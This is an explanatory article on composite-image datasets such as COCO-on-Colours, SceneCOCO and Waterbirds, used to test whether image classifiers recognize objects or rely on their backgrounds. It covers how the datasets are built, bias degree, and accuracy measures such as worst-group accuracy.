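# Colored-object and scene-background datasets: testing whether vision models recognize the object or its background

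## Why researchers paste objects onto chosen backgrounds

Researchers use colored-object and scene-background datasets to test whether image-recognition software recognizes an object or the kind of place where such objects usually stand. Ordinary photographs leave this question open. Each picture in these datasets is a composite image, made by cutting an object out of a photograph and pasting it onto a separately chosen plain color or landscape. During training, each kind of object appears mostly on its own background. At test time, the experimenter breaks that pairing and counts how many objects the software still names correctly. COCO-on-Colours, COCO-on-Places, ColoredObject, SceneObject and SceneCOCO all follow this plan.

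### How a background becomes a shortcut

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a probability for every label on the list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, functions with millions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting those numbers on labeled examples. A loss function measures how far the output for an image lies from the correct label. With the usual choice, cross-entropy, the loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the function $f$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images $x_i$ and their labels $y_i$:

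$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk, hence the name empirical risk minimization, or ERM.

The formula for empirical risk minimization (ERM) doesn't distinguish the object's pixels from the background's. Suppose a training set holds equal numbers of cows and camels, with 90% of the cows on grass and 90% of the camels on sand. A network that has learned nothing gives each animal a probability of 0.5, for an average loss of 0.69. A network that uses only the ground, and gives "cow" a probability of 0.9 on grass and 0.1 on sand, has a loss of 0.33. A network that uses only the animal, and is right 90% of the time, also has a loss of 0.33. Combining the two cues lowers the loss to 0.18 if their errors are independent. So as long as the network can't identify the animals perfectly by their appearance, ERM favors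 using the ground too.

The grass is also easy to detect. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), which uses the same two animals, notes that background color is a very easy signal and that relying on it barely increases the loss. Backgrounds carry label information in real photographs too. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took photographs from nine broad classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled pictures, and blacked out or covered the objects. Networks trained on these altered images classified 40–50% of test images correctly, compared with 11% for guessing.

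*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives a small regression example in which the preference for the wrong cue can be calculated exactly. A variable $X_1$ causes the target $Y$, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$, with noise of variance 1. In an image, $X_1$ would correspond to the animal and $X_2$ to the landscape. The least-squares prediction of $Y$ from both variables puts weight $1/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_1$ and $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+1)$ on $X_2$. With $\sigma^2 = 10$, the cause gets a weight of 1/11 and the by-product gets 10/11. This is the best available prediction as long as the relationship between $X_2$ and $Y$ holds. If someone sets $X_2$ to a million, the prediction becomes very large too, even though the link between $X_1$ and $Y$ has not changed.

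In the cow example, grass is a shortcut, meaning a cue that predicts the label in the training data but does not define the class. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses the word for a decision rule based on such a cue, defined as one that does well on new images drawn the same way as the training images and badly on images that differ from them systematically. In-distribution accuracy is accuracy on new images whose objects and backgrounds pair up as they did in training, with most of the cows on grass again. A distribution shift is a change between training and later use in what the images contain or which things appear together, such as a herd on a beach.

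Accuracy on images from the training distribution cannot expose a shortcut, because the shortcut works on those images too. Geirhos and colleagues demonstrate this with a toy network that learns to tell stars from moons. In its training images, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network does very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy falls to random guessing when the layout changes, because it learned position. People would have expected it to learn shape, but the training images fit both rules equally well, so no network could have inferred from them which one the experimenters intended.

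### What camera traps showed, and what they left open

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows that the researchers ran through a commercial labeling service. The service returned "cow" for an alpine pasture, no animal for one beach scene, and only "mammal" for another. The cow on the beach has become a stock example, and later papers often misreport its origin. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020), for instance, incorrectly says that Beery and colleagues trained a network to tell cows from camels. Arjovsky and colleagues described a network that confuses cows with green landscapes, but only as a thought experiment.

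Beery and colleagues tested a classifier on pictures of coyotes, bobcats and other animals of the American Southwest. The pictures come from camera traps, which fire when something warm or moving passes. Each camera stays in one place, so it records nearly the same background for months. The dataset has 57,868 images from 20 locations, in 15 classes. Ten locations supplied the training images, taken on even-numbered days, and the same ten supplied a test set from odd-numbered days. Nine other locations supplied a second test set, and the last one was used for tuning. The classifier was Inception-v3, a standard network at the time, pretrained on ImageNet.

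On whole images, excluding empty frames, the network mislabeled 19.06% of pictures from locations in its training data and 41.04% of those from new locations. When images were cropped to the area around the animal, quadrupling the training data per location raised accuracy at new locations by less than three percentage points.

*Recognition in Terra Incognita* only partly supports the natural explanation for this result, that the network had partly learned the rocks and bushes in front of each camera. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), a paper on recognizing British wildlife, explains the result that way and cites a similar one from Canadian parks, where the best network's accuracy fell from 95.6% at its training locations to 68.7% at unseen ones. When Beery and colleagues trained and tested on crops around the animals, the error was 8.14% at familiar locations and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping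 halved the gap in percentage points, but the relative gap grew from 115% more errors at new locations to 140% more. If the background were the whole explanation, removing most of it should have reduced the gap further. But a rectangular crop still includes some ground and foliage around the animal, so the result doesn't rule out the background as the cause.

Newer systems have narrowed the gap in places. In *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) tested a classifier that identifies African wildlife in cropped images. It named the right species in 90.1% of 31,131 images from three countries that were not represented in its training data. Accuracy still varies widely between cameras. In *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran BioCLIP 2, a large model for biological images, at 546 camera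 traps without further training on images from any of them. Accuracy exceeded 90% at 161 traps and was between 50% and 80% at 162 others.

These figures don't isolate the cue that failed, because moving a camera changes many things at once. Some of the cameras in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* used infrared and others a white flash. Animals also pass at different distances and angles, and one bobcat in an unfamiliar pose was misclassified as a raccoon. Each location has its own mix of species too, although Beery and colleagues found the overall mix similar in the two test sets and doubt that it explains the drop in performance.

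Some locations may simply yield harder pictures, which researchers can check by running a model that never trained on any of the cameras. Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo (2026), in *WildIng*, report such a test on animal crops from the same dataset. CLIP, a general model from OpenAI that matches pictures to text, scored 39.14% at the "familiar" locations and 34.67% at the "new" ones, though all of them were new to CLIP. The best model that did train on the familiar locations fell from 91.70% to 84.47%. CLIP's drop of about 4.5 points can't simply be subtracted from the trained model's drop of about 7.2, because their accuracy levels are so different, but the comparison makes it hard to blame the whole drop on memorized scenery.

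The same trouble arises when researchers sort photographs by background on purpose. The CounterAnimals dataset contrasts animals in common settings, such as polar bears on snow, with the same species in unusual ones, such as polar bears on dirt. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP's accuracy differed by 15.0 percentage points between the two groups. When they cut out the animals and put them on plain gray, the gap only fell to 8.5 points. It should have vanished if the backgrounds alone had caused it, so the animals photographed in unusual settings must also be harder to recognize for other reasons. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) makes the general point that a drop in accuracy on such benchmarks does not prove that a model relied on the background, nor does high accuracy prove that it used the object.

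### The controlled test

Pasting objects onto backgrounds removes this ambiguity by separating the things that vary together in photographs. Ahmed, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Generalisation with Group Invariant Predictions*, the paper that introduced COCO-on-Colours and COCO-on-Places, describe an image as a composition $x = C(h_s, h_n)$. Here $h_s$ stands for the features that make the object what it is, and $h_n$ for everything that does not bear on its class, in this case the background. In a photograph nature and the photographer settle both together. In a composite image the experimenter holds $h_s$ fixed and picks $h_n$. The test then runs as follows:

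1. Assign each class a background of its own, the biasing background, and paste most of the class's training objects onto it.
2. Train a network on these images in the ordinary way.
3. Paste new objects onto backgrounds according to the training rule, and measure in-distribution accuracy.
4. Paste test objects from the same classes onto backgrounds that break the rule, and measure accuracy again.

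The objects in steps 3 and 4 come from the same pool, so their poses, sizes and lighting are alike in both tests. The traces of cutting and pasting are also alike, and the network has seen such traces throughout training. The tests differ only in the background and its relation to the class, so if accuracy falls between them, the change of background caused the fall.

Pasting objects onto chosen backgrounds also lets researchers control the training set, which is much of the method's value. They can weaken the correlation between class and background, retrain the model, and check whether its accuracy drops less when the backgrounds change. This tests how training data causes a model to rely on the background, and it requires a training set built for the purpose.

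Many other background tests supply only test images, which researchers use to examine models already trained on pictures whose backgrounds nobody arranged. A well-known example is *ObjectNet*, in which Barbu, Mayo and colleagues borrowed the idea of experimental controls from other sciences and collected photographs of objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints. Recognition performance fell by 40–45% relative to other benchmarks. The license forbids using the images to tune a model, as *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) notes. A test-only set can show that a model in actual use has a weakness, which a small network trained on composite images cannot. But ObjectNet varies background, rotation and viewpoint together, so the drop cannot be attributed to background alone. Nor can any test-only set reveal which property of the training data produced the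 weakness.

The work of Xiao and colleagues shows how much that last limit matters. They pasted objects from ImageNet onto backgrounds from the same class or from a random class, and measured reliance on backgrounds by the difference in accuracy. On the same test images, the difference was 6 to 14 percentage points for models trained on all of ImageNet and 13 to 22 for models the team trained on just nine broad classes. It remained unclear why the first group relied less on backgrounds. A preliminary check supported neither of the two explanations they tried, the larger number of images and the finer division into classes. The result was much easier to interpret when they changed the training images themselves. A network trained on objects with random backgrounds did 17.3 points better on such images than a network trained on the original photographs.

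Researchers running a controlled test must still decide which label counts as correct. They choose the class of the object, whatever lies behind it. A network that calls a cow on sand a camel has therefore made a mistake, even if relying on the ground worked well on the training images. Outside the laboratory, a background can be real evidence about an object, and Ahmed and colleagues say openly that they are assuming this rule. They expect the features people would cite in naming an object to keep predicting its class, and background cues to be less reliable.

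Ahmed and colleagues also grant that when a simple cue fits every training image, using it is arguably the desirable behavior, in the spirit of Occam's razor. If all chairs are red, redness is a reasonable sign of a chair. But if a few chairs in the training set are not red, while every chair still has a back and legs, the data give a reason to trust shape over color. Ahmed and colleagues therefore leave a minority of training images without the biasing background.

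## How the colored-background and scene-background datasets are built

The builder of such a dataset chooses what the minority images show in place of the biasing background, and that choice affects why a network fails. Colored MNIST, by Arjovsky and colleagues, is the best-known older dataset of this kind. Its minority images show the other class's color, and networks fail on it because many of the labels are deliberately wrong.

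### Colored MNIST and its wrong labels

MNIST is a collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits. Arjovsky and colleagues gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and the digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped each image's label with 25% probability. They colored each digit red or green according to its resulting label, then reversed the color in 20% of the images in one half of the training data, 10% of those in the other half, and 90% of the test images.

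After the flips, a digit's shape predicts its label only 75% of the time, even for a network that reads every digit perfectly. Color predicts the label 85% of the time, averaged over the training data. Color is right and shape wrong in 21% of the training images (0.85 × 0.25), while the reverse is true in 11% (0.15 × 0.75). So the most accurate rule for the training data is to always follow color. On the test images, that rule is right 10% of the time, while following shape is still right 75% of the time.

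Ahmed and colleagues object to this design. They argue that reversed colors alone would be less of a problem for ERM, and that a network relies on color only because the labels are flipped often enough to force it to. They think a good testbed should expose the failure without changing any true labels.

The two designs test different things. On the two-class set, which has noisy labels, following color is the best way to fit the training data, so any method that only minimizes average loss will learn to follow color. When the labels are correct, as with the chairs that are mostly red, shape fits every training image and color fits only most of them. A network that can recognize the shapes but still follows color must do so because color is easier to learn. Label noise is still useful because it represents tasks in which the object doesn't fully determine the label, and it lets a reader calculate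 in advance the best possible score without color.

Ahmed and colleagues made their own Coloured MNIST with nine digits and correct labels. Each digit has its own color in 80% of its training images. The remaining 20% use ten other colors not assigned to any digit. Ahmed and colleagues also tried a variant in which these minority images reused the digits' assigned colors, so that a red 7, for example, would contradict the rule that red means 3. In that variant, the failure on images that recombined digits and colors almost disappeared.

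### COCO-on-Colours

COCO-on-Colours applies the same scheme to photographed objects. COCO is a large collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined the objects. The area inside an outline is called a mask. Ahmed and colleagues took nine classes from COCO: boat, airplane, truck, dog, zebra, horse, bird, train and bus. They kept a tenth class, motorcycle, out of training.

If a photograph shows several objects of the same class, the colored-background dataset uses the largest. The object is kept only if its mask covers at least 10,000 pixels, about 3% of a typical 640 by 480 COCO photograph. The cut-out is then placed on a plain color, and the picture is shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. If the whole frame is shrunk, an object of the minimum size covers about 130 of the 4,096 pixels, a patch of roughly 11 by 12.

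Each of the nine classes has 800 training images, 100 validation images for tuning and 100 test images. With the 80/20 split, 640 of a class's training images show its biasing color and 160 show some other color. Across all nine classes, 1,440 of the 7,200 training images are minority images.

The nine biasing colors are the ones from Coloured MNIST. As red, green and blue values from 0 to 255, they are dark green (0, 100, 0), rosy brown (188, 143, 143), red (255, 0, 0), gold (255, 215, 0), bright green (0, 255, 0), royal blue (65, 105, 225), cyan (0, 225, 225), blue (0, 0, 255) and pink (255, 20, 147). The ten minority colors must each lie at least 50 units from every biasing color, where the distance between two colors is

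$$d = \sqrt{(r_1-r_2)^2 + (g_1-g_2)^2 + (b_1-b_2)^2}.$$

Ahmed and colleagues reserve ten more colors for validation and another ten for testing, each at least 50 units from all the other colors.

Fifty units is a fairly short distance, since black and white are 442 units apart and the two closest biasing colors, blue and royal blue, are 127 apart. The rule would count (205, 0, 0) as an unseen color, although it is only a slightly darker red, exactly 50 units from the biasing red. A network that has learned to associate red with one class may well respond to that shade in the same way.

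The test objects appear in three versions. In the in-distribution set, the colors follow the training scheme, including its 20% of exceptions. In the recombined set, every object gets the biasing color of another class, chosen at random. In the third set, the objects appear on the reserved colors, which are not used in training. Ahmed and colleagues mainly tune methods on a validation set that is half recombined and half unseen colors, so the tuning already uses examples of both kinds of change.

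In a fourth test, Ahmed and colleagues put 100 motorcycles on the biasing colors and record the classifier's confidence. None of the nine labels is correct for a motorcycle, so confidence should drop. But a classifier that relies on color will probably stay confident, because it was trained on hundreds of images with the same color.

### COCO-on-Places

COCO-on-Places uses the same objects and the same procedure, but with photographs from Places, a database of 10 million pictures sorted by type of scene. Ahmed and colleagues use 19 scene types and give each of them one role:

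| Role | Scenes |
| --- | --- |
| Biasing backgrounds | beach (boat), canyon (airplane), building facade (truck), staircase (dog), sandy desert (zebra), crevasse (horse), bamboo forest (bird), broadleaf forest (train), ball pit (bus) |
| Minority training images | kasbah, lighthouse, pagoda, rock arch |
| Unseen backgrounds for validation | oast house, orchard, viaduct |
| Unseen backgrounds for testing | water tower, waterfall, zen garden |

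Most of these pairings are arbitrary. Boats do appear at beaches, but buses don't appear in ball pits, and horses rarely appear in crevasses. This is an advantage for a network trained from scratch. It starts with no associations between objects and places, so any difference in how it handles a bus on a staircase and a bus in a ball pit comes from the training images.

The minority scenes are not tied to particular classes, so in a training image of a dog on a rock arch, only the dog identifies the class.

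A scene is a much looser category than a color. Two pictures of a canyon differ in light, distance and layout, so the network has to learn something canyon pictures share. Ahmed and colleagues chose scenes with an obvious and distinct color or texture, which makes that easier. They have no equivalent of the 50-unit rule for scenes, and some unseen scenes may look a lot like a biasing background. For example, many waterfalls have broadleaf forest around them.

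Researchers can download a sample copy of the two COCO datasets or build new ones. Ahmed and colleagues released code that builds them from COCO and Places, which users have to obtain separately. Two laboratories can therefore have different images under the same dataset name, even if both follow the same procedure.

### Bias degree and environments

Later papers use a single number to describe how strongly class and background are linked. Xu and Jaakkola (2021), in *Learning Representations that Support Robust Transfer of Predictors*, call this number the bias degree and define it as the share of images that follow a one-to-one pairing of classes and backgrounds. The other images get random backgrounds.

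Xu and Jaakkola divide the data into portions called environments and set a separate bias degree for each. The two halves of the original Colored MNIST training data are also environments, with color matching the label in 80% of one and 90% of the other. The link between background and class varies in strength across environments, while the link between object and class stays the same. ERM pools the environments and loses this information, but several other training methods use it.

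Two training sets can have the same bias degree and still differ a lot, depending on what stands behind the exceptions. Let $b$ be the bias degree and $K$ the number of backgrounds. If the exceptions draw at random from the same $K$ backgrounds, some of them get their own class's background by chance. The share of images that show it is then

$$m = b + \frac{1-b}{K}.$$

With a bias degree of 80% and ten backgrounds, 82% of the images have their own class's background and 18% have another class's. If all classes are the same size, 82% of the images with a gold background therefore belong to the class assigned that color.

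COCO-on-Colours also gives 80% of its images their class's biasing color, but the 1,440 minority images never use a biasing color. Every training image with a gold background belongs to the same class, so gold predicts that class perfectly. The training set has no examples of a biasing color behind the wrong object, which are common in the random version.

The formula also applies to test images. At a bias degree of zero, $m = 1/K$ and objects are paired with backgrounds at random, so with ten backgrounds a tenth of the objects still appear on their own class's background, but none do in the recombined tests of Ahmed and colleagues.

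### ColoredObject, SceneObject and SceneCOCO

Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021) introduced ColoredObject and SceneObject in *Can Subnetwork Structure Be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?* They wanted to know whether a network that relies on a shortcut still contains a smaller network that doesn't. The paper's co-authors Aaron Courville and Yilun Xu also co-wrote papers on related datasets, Courville on COCO-on-Places and Xu on SceneCOCO.

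Later researchers used ColoredObject and SceneObject to test methods for removing parts of a network. *SFP* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes ten COCO classes on ten plain colors in ColoredObject and on ten Places scenes in SceneObject. An earlier version of the paper, *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* (2022), gives the same settings. The datasets have two training environments. Wang and colleagues made the link between object class and background stronger in SceneObject to make it more difficult.

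SceneCOCO has 10,000 images in ten classes, because Xu and Jaakkola put the motorcycle back among the ordinary classes. For each run, they pick ten scenes from the 19 in COCO-on-Places and pair them with the objects at random. A scene that Ahmed and colleagues reserved for testing, such as the waterfall, can therefore become a biasing background.

| Dataset | Settings from | Classes | Images | Bias degree in training | Backgrounds of the exceptions | Backgrounds at test |
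| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-on-Colours | Ahmed and colleagues | 9, plus motorcycle for a separate test | 7,200 for training, 900 for testing | 80%, in a single training set | ten other colors | as in training, recombined, or unseen |
| COCO-on-Places | Ahmed and colleagues | 9, plus motorcycle for a separate test | 7,200 for training, 900 for testing | 80%, in a single training set | four other scenes | as in training, recombined, or unseen |
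| ColoredObject | Wang and colleagues | 10 | not stated in the main text | 80% and 60% | random colors | random pairing |
| SceneObject | Wang and colleagues | 10 | not stated in the main text | 90% and 70% | random scenes | random pairing |
| SceneCOCO | Xu and Jaakkola | 10 | 2,600 in each of two training environments, 2,600 for testing, 2,200 for validation | 90%, and between 50% and 80% | random scenes | random pairing |

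The datasets in the last three rows of the table all have contradictions in their training data. In SceneCOCO, if the random scenes come from the same ten scenes, about 9% of the images in the first environment show another class's scene. In the second environment, 18% to 45% do, depending on the setting. In total, that is roughly 700 to 1,400 of the 5,200 training images. COCO-on-Places has no contradictions, although it also puts COCO objects on Places scenes.

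The bias degree of SceneCOCO's first environment is not entirely clear. Xu and Jaakkola give 90% in the main text but 100% in the appendix. One of their later experiments uses 90% and 60%, which agrees with the main text. The difference matters because at 100% the first environment contains no exceptions to the bias.

The published margins of error also measure different things in each paper. Ahmed and colleagues average five runs, using the object-scene pairings in their list. Xu and Jaakkola average ten runs, drawing new scenes and pairings for each. Their margins therefore include variation from the random draw, such as whether two of the ten scenes look alike.

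The name Colored MNIST causes the most confusion. Arjovsky and colleagues' version has two classes, a colored digit, and wrong labels on a quarter of the images. Ahmed and colleagues' version has nine classes and correct labels. Xu and Jaakkola's version has ten classes, and the digit color is the shortcut while the background color carries no information about the class. Wang and colleagues use a version called Full-colored-MNIST, in which the background color is the shortcut.

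Because of these differences, scores from different papers can't be safely compared without checking the settings. The same classifier, if it used only the background, would get about a tenth of the SceneObject test right and none of the recombined COCO-on-Places test. Random guessing gets 11% with nine classes and 10% with ten. Training set size also matters. If classes are equal in size, SceneCOCO has 520 training images per class and COCO-on-Places has 800.

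The later papers include a reference network trained without the bias. Wang and colleagues train theirs on images with a bias degree of zero, and Xu and Jaakkola train theirs on images like those in the test. The reference network's score indicates how hard the objects are to recognize when the background offers no clue. Without it, a low score could mean either that the background misled the network being tested or that 64 by 64 pixels are too few to tell a truck from a bus.

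### Waterbirds

Waterbirds has become more widely used than any of these, and it is simpler. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by pasting birds from the Caltech-UCSD Birds dataset onto scenes from Places. There are two classes, landbirds and waterbirds, and two types of background, land and water. The training images fall into four groups:

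| | Land background | Water background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The four groups add up to 4,795 images. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the same total for the training set, along with 1,199 validation images and 5,794 test images. In each class, 95% of the training birds have the matching background, so the bias degree is the same for both. But a land background predicts the class more reliably than a water background because landbirds outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one. Of the training birds on land backgrounds, 98% are landbirds, while 85% of those on water backgrounds are waterbirds.

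The difficult group is the 56 training images of waterbirds on land, which make up about 1% of the data. A large network can memorize that many images individually, and may then learn little from them about waterbirds on land in general.

*Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the Waterbirds test images as balanced across the combinations of bird and background, which removes the correlation found in the training set. With only two backgrounds, about half the test birds still appear on the matching one, compared with a tenth of the objects in the ten-class sets with random pairing. Average accuracy can therefore look acceptable even when a network relies heavily on the background, which is one reason researchers usually report worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

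The training pairings in Waterbirds are natural, unlike the bus in the ball pit. A duck on a lake is a more common sight than a duck in a forest. The minority images may therefore be unlike most of what a network pretrained on ordinary photographs was trained on. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* uses Waterbirds images at 224 by 224 pixels, which is about 12 times as many pixels as images in the COCO-based sets have.

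Waterbirds also exists in several versions. Sagawa and colleagues published scripts that let users change the backgrounds or the group sizes. In the standard version, three landbird species are wrongly labeled as waterbirds. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) tests methods on a variant with a different mix of species in the minority groups, which should be harder. Two of the methods did better on the variant than on the original, which the paper attributes to the labeling error. The paper also reports results on a corrected copy.

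### What cutting and pasting adds to a picture

The most obvious peculiarity of composite images is the edge of the cut-out object. A hand-drawn outline rarely follows an object exactly, so it tends to cut off some of the object or include a little of the original background. These errors matter at 64 by 64 pixels because an object of the minimum size in COCO-on-Colours covers only about 130 pixels, and roughly a third of them lie along its edge if the object is compact.

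The leftover rim of original background can hint at the object's class. A boat may keep a thin line of sea around its hull, and an airplane may keep a fringe of sky. The rim stays around the object on every new background, so a network could use it in all the tests, including those with recombined backgrounds. Some of the accuracy that appears to come from the object might come from this rim instead.

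Masks also preserve the outlines of things that stood in front of the object. If the photograph showed someone riding a horse, the cut-out horse can have a gap in the shape of the rider's leg. Such gaps are more common in some classes than in others, and a network can learn them. It is debatable whether using these gaps is part of recognizing a horse.

Scale and position are often wrong as well. An object's size in the composite depends on how close the original photographer stood, not on the new background. A dog can end up taller than the staircase behind it, and a train can float among the treetops. The object and the background may also be lit from different directions. Like the leftover rims, these errors don't invalidate the comparison between tests, but they make it harder to say how large the drop in accuracy would be in real photographs, where size, shadows and contact with the ground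 help to separate an object from its surroundings.

Scene backgrounds, unlike plain colors, can already contain objects. Places sorts its pictures by type of scene, so a picture of a beach may include a boat. If a dataset builder pastes a dog onto that beach, a network that answers "boat" is naming an object that is in the image, so the error is not entirely due to confusing the background with the object.

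The object's own color matters more on plain-color backgrounds. A red bus is hard to see on red, while a zebra stands out on almost any color. The 50-unit rule ensures that the background colors differ from one another, but not that they differ from the object's color. Some errors on a new background color may therefore come from poor contrast rather than shortcuts.

An object's color can also be a clue to its class, since zebras are black and white and many boats are white. In some of their SceneCOCO experiments, Xu and Jaakkola give each object a color drawn at random from a small set, so that color does not predict class, and use different sets of colors in different environments. When the scenes were unrelated to the classes, new object colors did little harm. ERM scored 64.3% on them, compared with 66.9% for a network trained on images like those in the test. When the scenes were tied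 to the classes, the change in object color lowered the accuracy of every method they tried.

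## What accuracy means on familiar, recombined and unseen backgrounds

On COCO-on-Colours, ordinarily trained networks correctly classified 91% of the objects in one test set and 1% in another, although both sets contained the same nine classes. To interpret these accuracies, a reader needs to know how the experimenter chose the backgrounds and what a network could have scored by using the background alone.

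### How each test chooses its objects and backgrounds

Ahmed and colleagues define their tests through the composition $x = C(h_s, h_n)$ of object features $h_s$ and background features $h_n$. If $y$ is the object's class and $\hat y(x)$ is the label that the network returns, accuracy is the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\hat y(C(h_s,h_n)) = y\}\big],$$

where the term in brackets equals 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one. The tests differ only in how the experimenter draws $h_s$ and $h_n$. In the table below, $p(h_n \mid y)$ is the distribution of backgrounds behind class $y$ in training, and $p(h_n)$ is their distribution over the whole training set. A crossed-out tilde means a draw from outside the distribution.

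| Test images | Object | Background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y)$ |
| Recombined backgrounds | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n \mid y')$ for a random class $y' \neq y$ |
| Unseen backgrounds | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \nsim p(h_n)$ |
| New object, familiar background | $h_s \nsim p(h_s)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n)$ |
| Random pairing | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n \sim p(h_n)$ |
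| Object only | $h_s \sim p(h_s \mid y)$ | $h_n = c$, one fixed plain background |

Ahmed and colleagues use the first four rules. The animals on plain gray that Rubinstein and colleagues showed to CLIP are object-only images.

In most in-distribution images, the background is one that usually appears with the object's class. In recombined images, the background is familiar but usually appears with a different class, so only the combination is new. (The formula is slightly looser than the datasets, because a literal draw from $p(h_n \mid y')$ would sometimes give a minority color, whereas Ahmed and colleagues use only the biasing colors.) A network may get a recombined image wrong because the background misled it, or because it could not recognize the object even without a misleading background.

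Unseen backgrounds remove the shortcut without adding a misleading one, which should leave the object as the only evidence. But they also bring colors or textures that were absent from training, and novelty alone can hurt a network's performance. *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) gives an example with photographs of people. A network trained only on people with black hair became less confident when everyone in the test had gray hair, even though hair color had carried no information about the label. When the researchers instead trained with a link between hair color and gender and reversed it in the test, the predictions reversed too. The gray-haired test corresponds to unseen backgrounds and the reversed link to recombined ones.

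Object-only images have the same problem as unseen backgrounds. They remove the scenery and any other objects in it, but plain gray is also a new background for a network that never trained on gray.

When objects and backgrounds are paired at random, some still match by chance, so relying on the background lowers accuracy less than in a fully recombined test. The sound-recognition benchmark *SpurAudio* (2026) includes a similar range of test conditions. Models classify a recording after receiving one or five labeled examples of each class. Accuracy was highest under standard sampling, lower when the background sounds no longer matched, and lowest when recordings most often shared a background with another class's examples.

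Papers give these tests different names, some of them misleading. In the recombined images of COCO-on-Places, Ahmed and colleagues put every object on another class's scene. *OccamNets* (2022) describes these backgrounds as "seen, but unbiased", which a reader could take to mean random pairing. Xu and Jaakkola call a change in the link between scenes and classes a label-correlated shift. They call a change in object color, which never predicted the class, a label-uncorrelated shift.

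A "bias degree of zero" is also ambiguous. Xu and Jaakkola define it as random pairing of objects and backgrounds, so a network that uses only the background scores about 10% with ten classes. *Adaptive Contextual Perception* (2023) instead reports the probability that an object appears on its own class's color, which is 1.0 and 0.7 in the two training environments and 0.0 in a test set of 2,000 images. Taken literally, 0.0 means that no object appears on its own class's color, so the same network would score 0%.

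### Two models with the same recombined accuracy

Suppose a dataset has ten classes and a bias degree of 0.8, and every image without its class's usual background has another class's background. Model A labels half of all images by their background and names the object correctly in 90% of the rest. Model B ignores backgrounds and names 45% of the objects correctly.

Let $q$ be the share of images that a model labels by background, $a$ its accuracy on the rest, and $m$ the share of test images whose background belongs to the object's own class. Then

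$$\text{accuracy} = qm + (1-q)\,a.$$

| Measure | $m$ | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.8 | 85% | 45% |
| Accuracy under random pairing | 0.1 | 50% | 45% |
| Recombined accuracy | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Background-following rate | 0 | 51% | 6% |

The two models are equally accurate on recombined backgrounds, but Model A already recognizes most objects and has to stop using the background, while Model B has to get better at recognizing objects.

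The background-following rate tells them apart. It is the share of recombined images that a model labels as the class to which the background belongs. If a model spreads its other mistakes evenly over the $K-1$ wrong classes, the rate is

$$F = q + \frac{(1-q)(1-a)}{K-1}.$$

The fraction counts accidental matches. Model B is wrong on 55% of the images, and a ninth of those mistakes happen to name the background's class, which gives 6%. Random guessing gives 10%, so a rate at or below that is no sign of a shortcut. Writing $R$ for recombined accuracy, one can solve for the share of images that the model labels by background:

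$$q = \frac{(K-1)F + R - 1}{K-2}.$$

This gives 0.5 for Model A and 0 for Model B. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (2018) used an earlier measure of this kind, scoring a network that had learned to name objects by color on the fraction of trials in which it chose the color match. Computing the rate for composite images requires no new data, only a record of which wrong label the network gave.

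Real networks don't choose between two rules at random, though, so $q$ is only a summary. A Model C might recognize 45% of the objects and use the background only when it fails to recognize one. It would score 89% in-distribution and 45% on recombined images, with a background-following rate of 55%. These results are close to Model A's, but Model A can recognize twice as many objects. Distinguishing the two models requires a test with backgrounds that are familiar to the network but don't help it identify the object.

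With two classes, the formula for $q$ is undefined because its denominator is zero. Every wrong answer on a recombined Waterbirds image is the background's class, whether the background caused the mistake or the bird was hard to identify. It is more useful to compare accuracy for the same class of bird on land and water backgrounds.

Worst-group accuracy, the usual measure on Waterbirds, makes such comparisons possible. *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) defines a group as one combination of a class with a value of the irrelevant attribute, here the background, and the measure is the lowest accuracy over all groups:

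$$\min_{g}\; \Pr\big(\hat y(x) = y \mid g\big), \qquad g = (\text{background}, \text{class}).$$

Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any pairing of object class and background, so good results on common pairings can't hide a failure on a rare one. However, it doesn't identify the cause of the failure. For example, if Model A is right on 95% of objects in every class on their usual backgrounds and 45% on other backgrounds, while Model B is right on 45% in both cases, both have a worst-group accuracy of 45%, even though only Model A does worse when the background changes.

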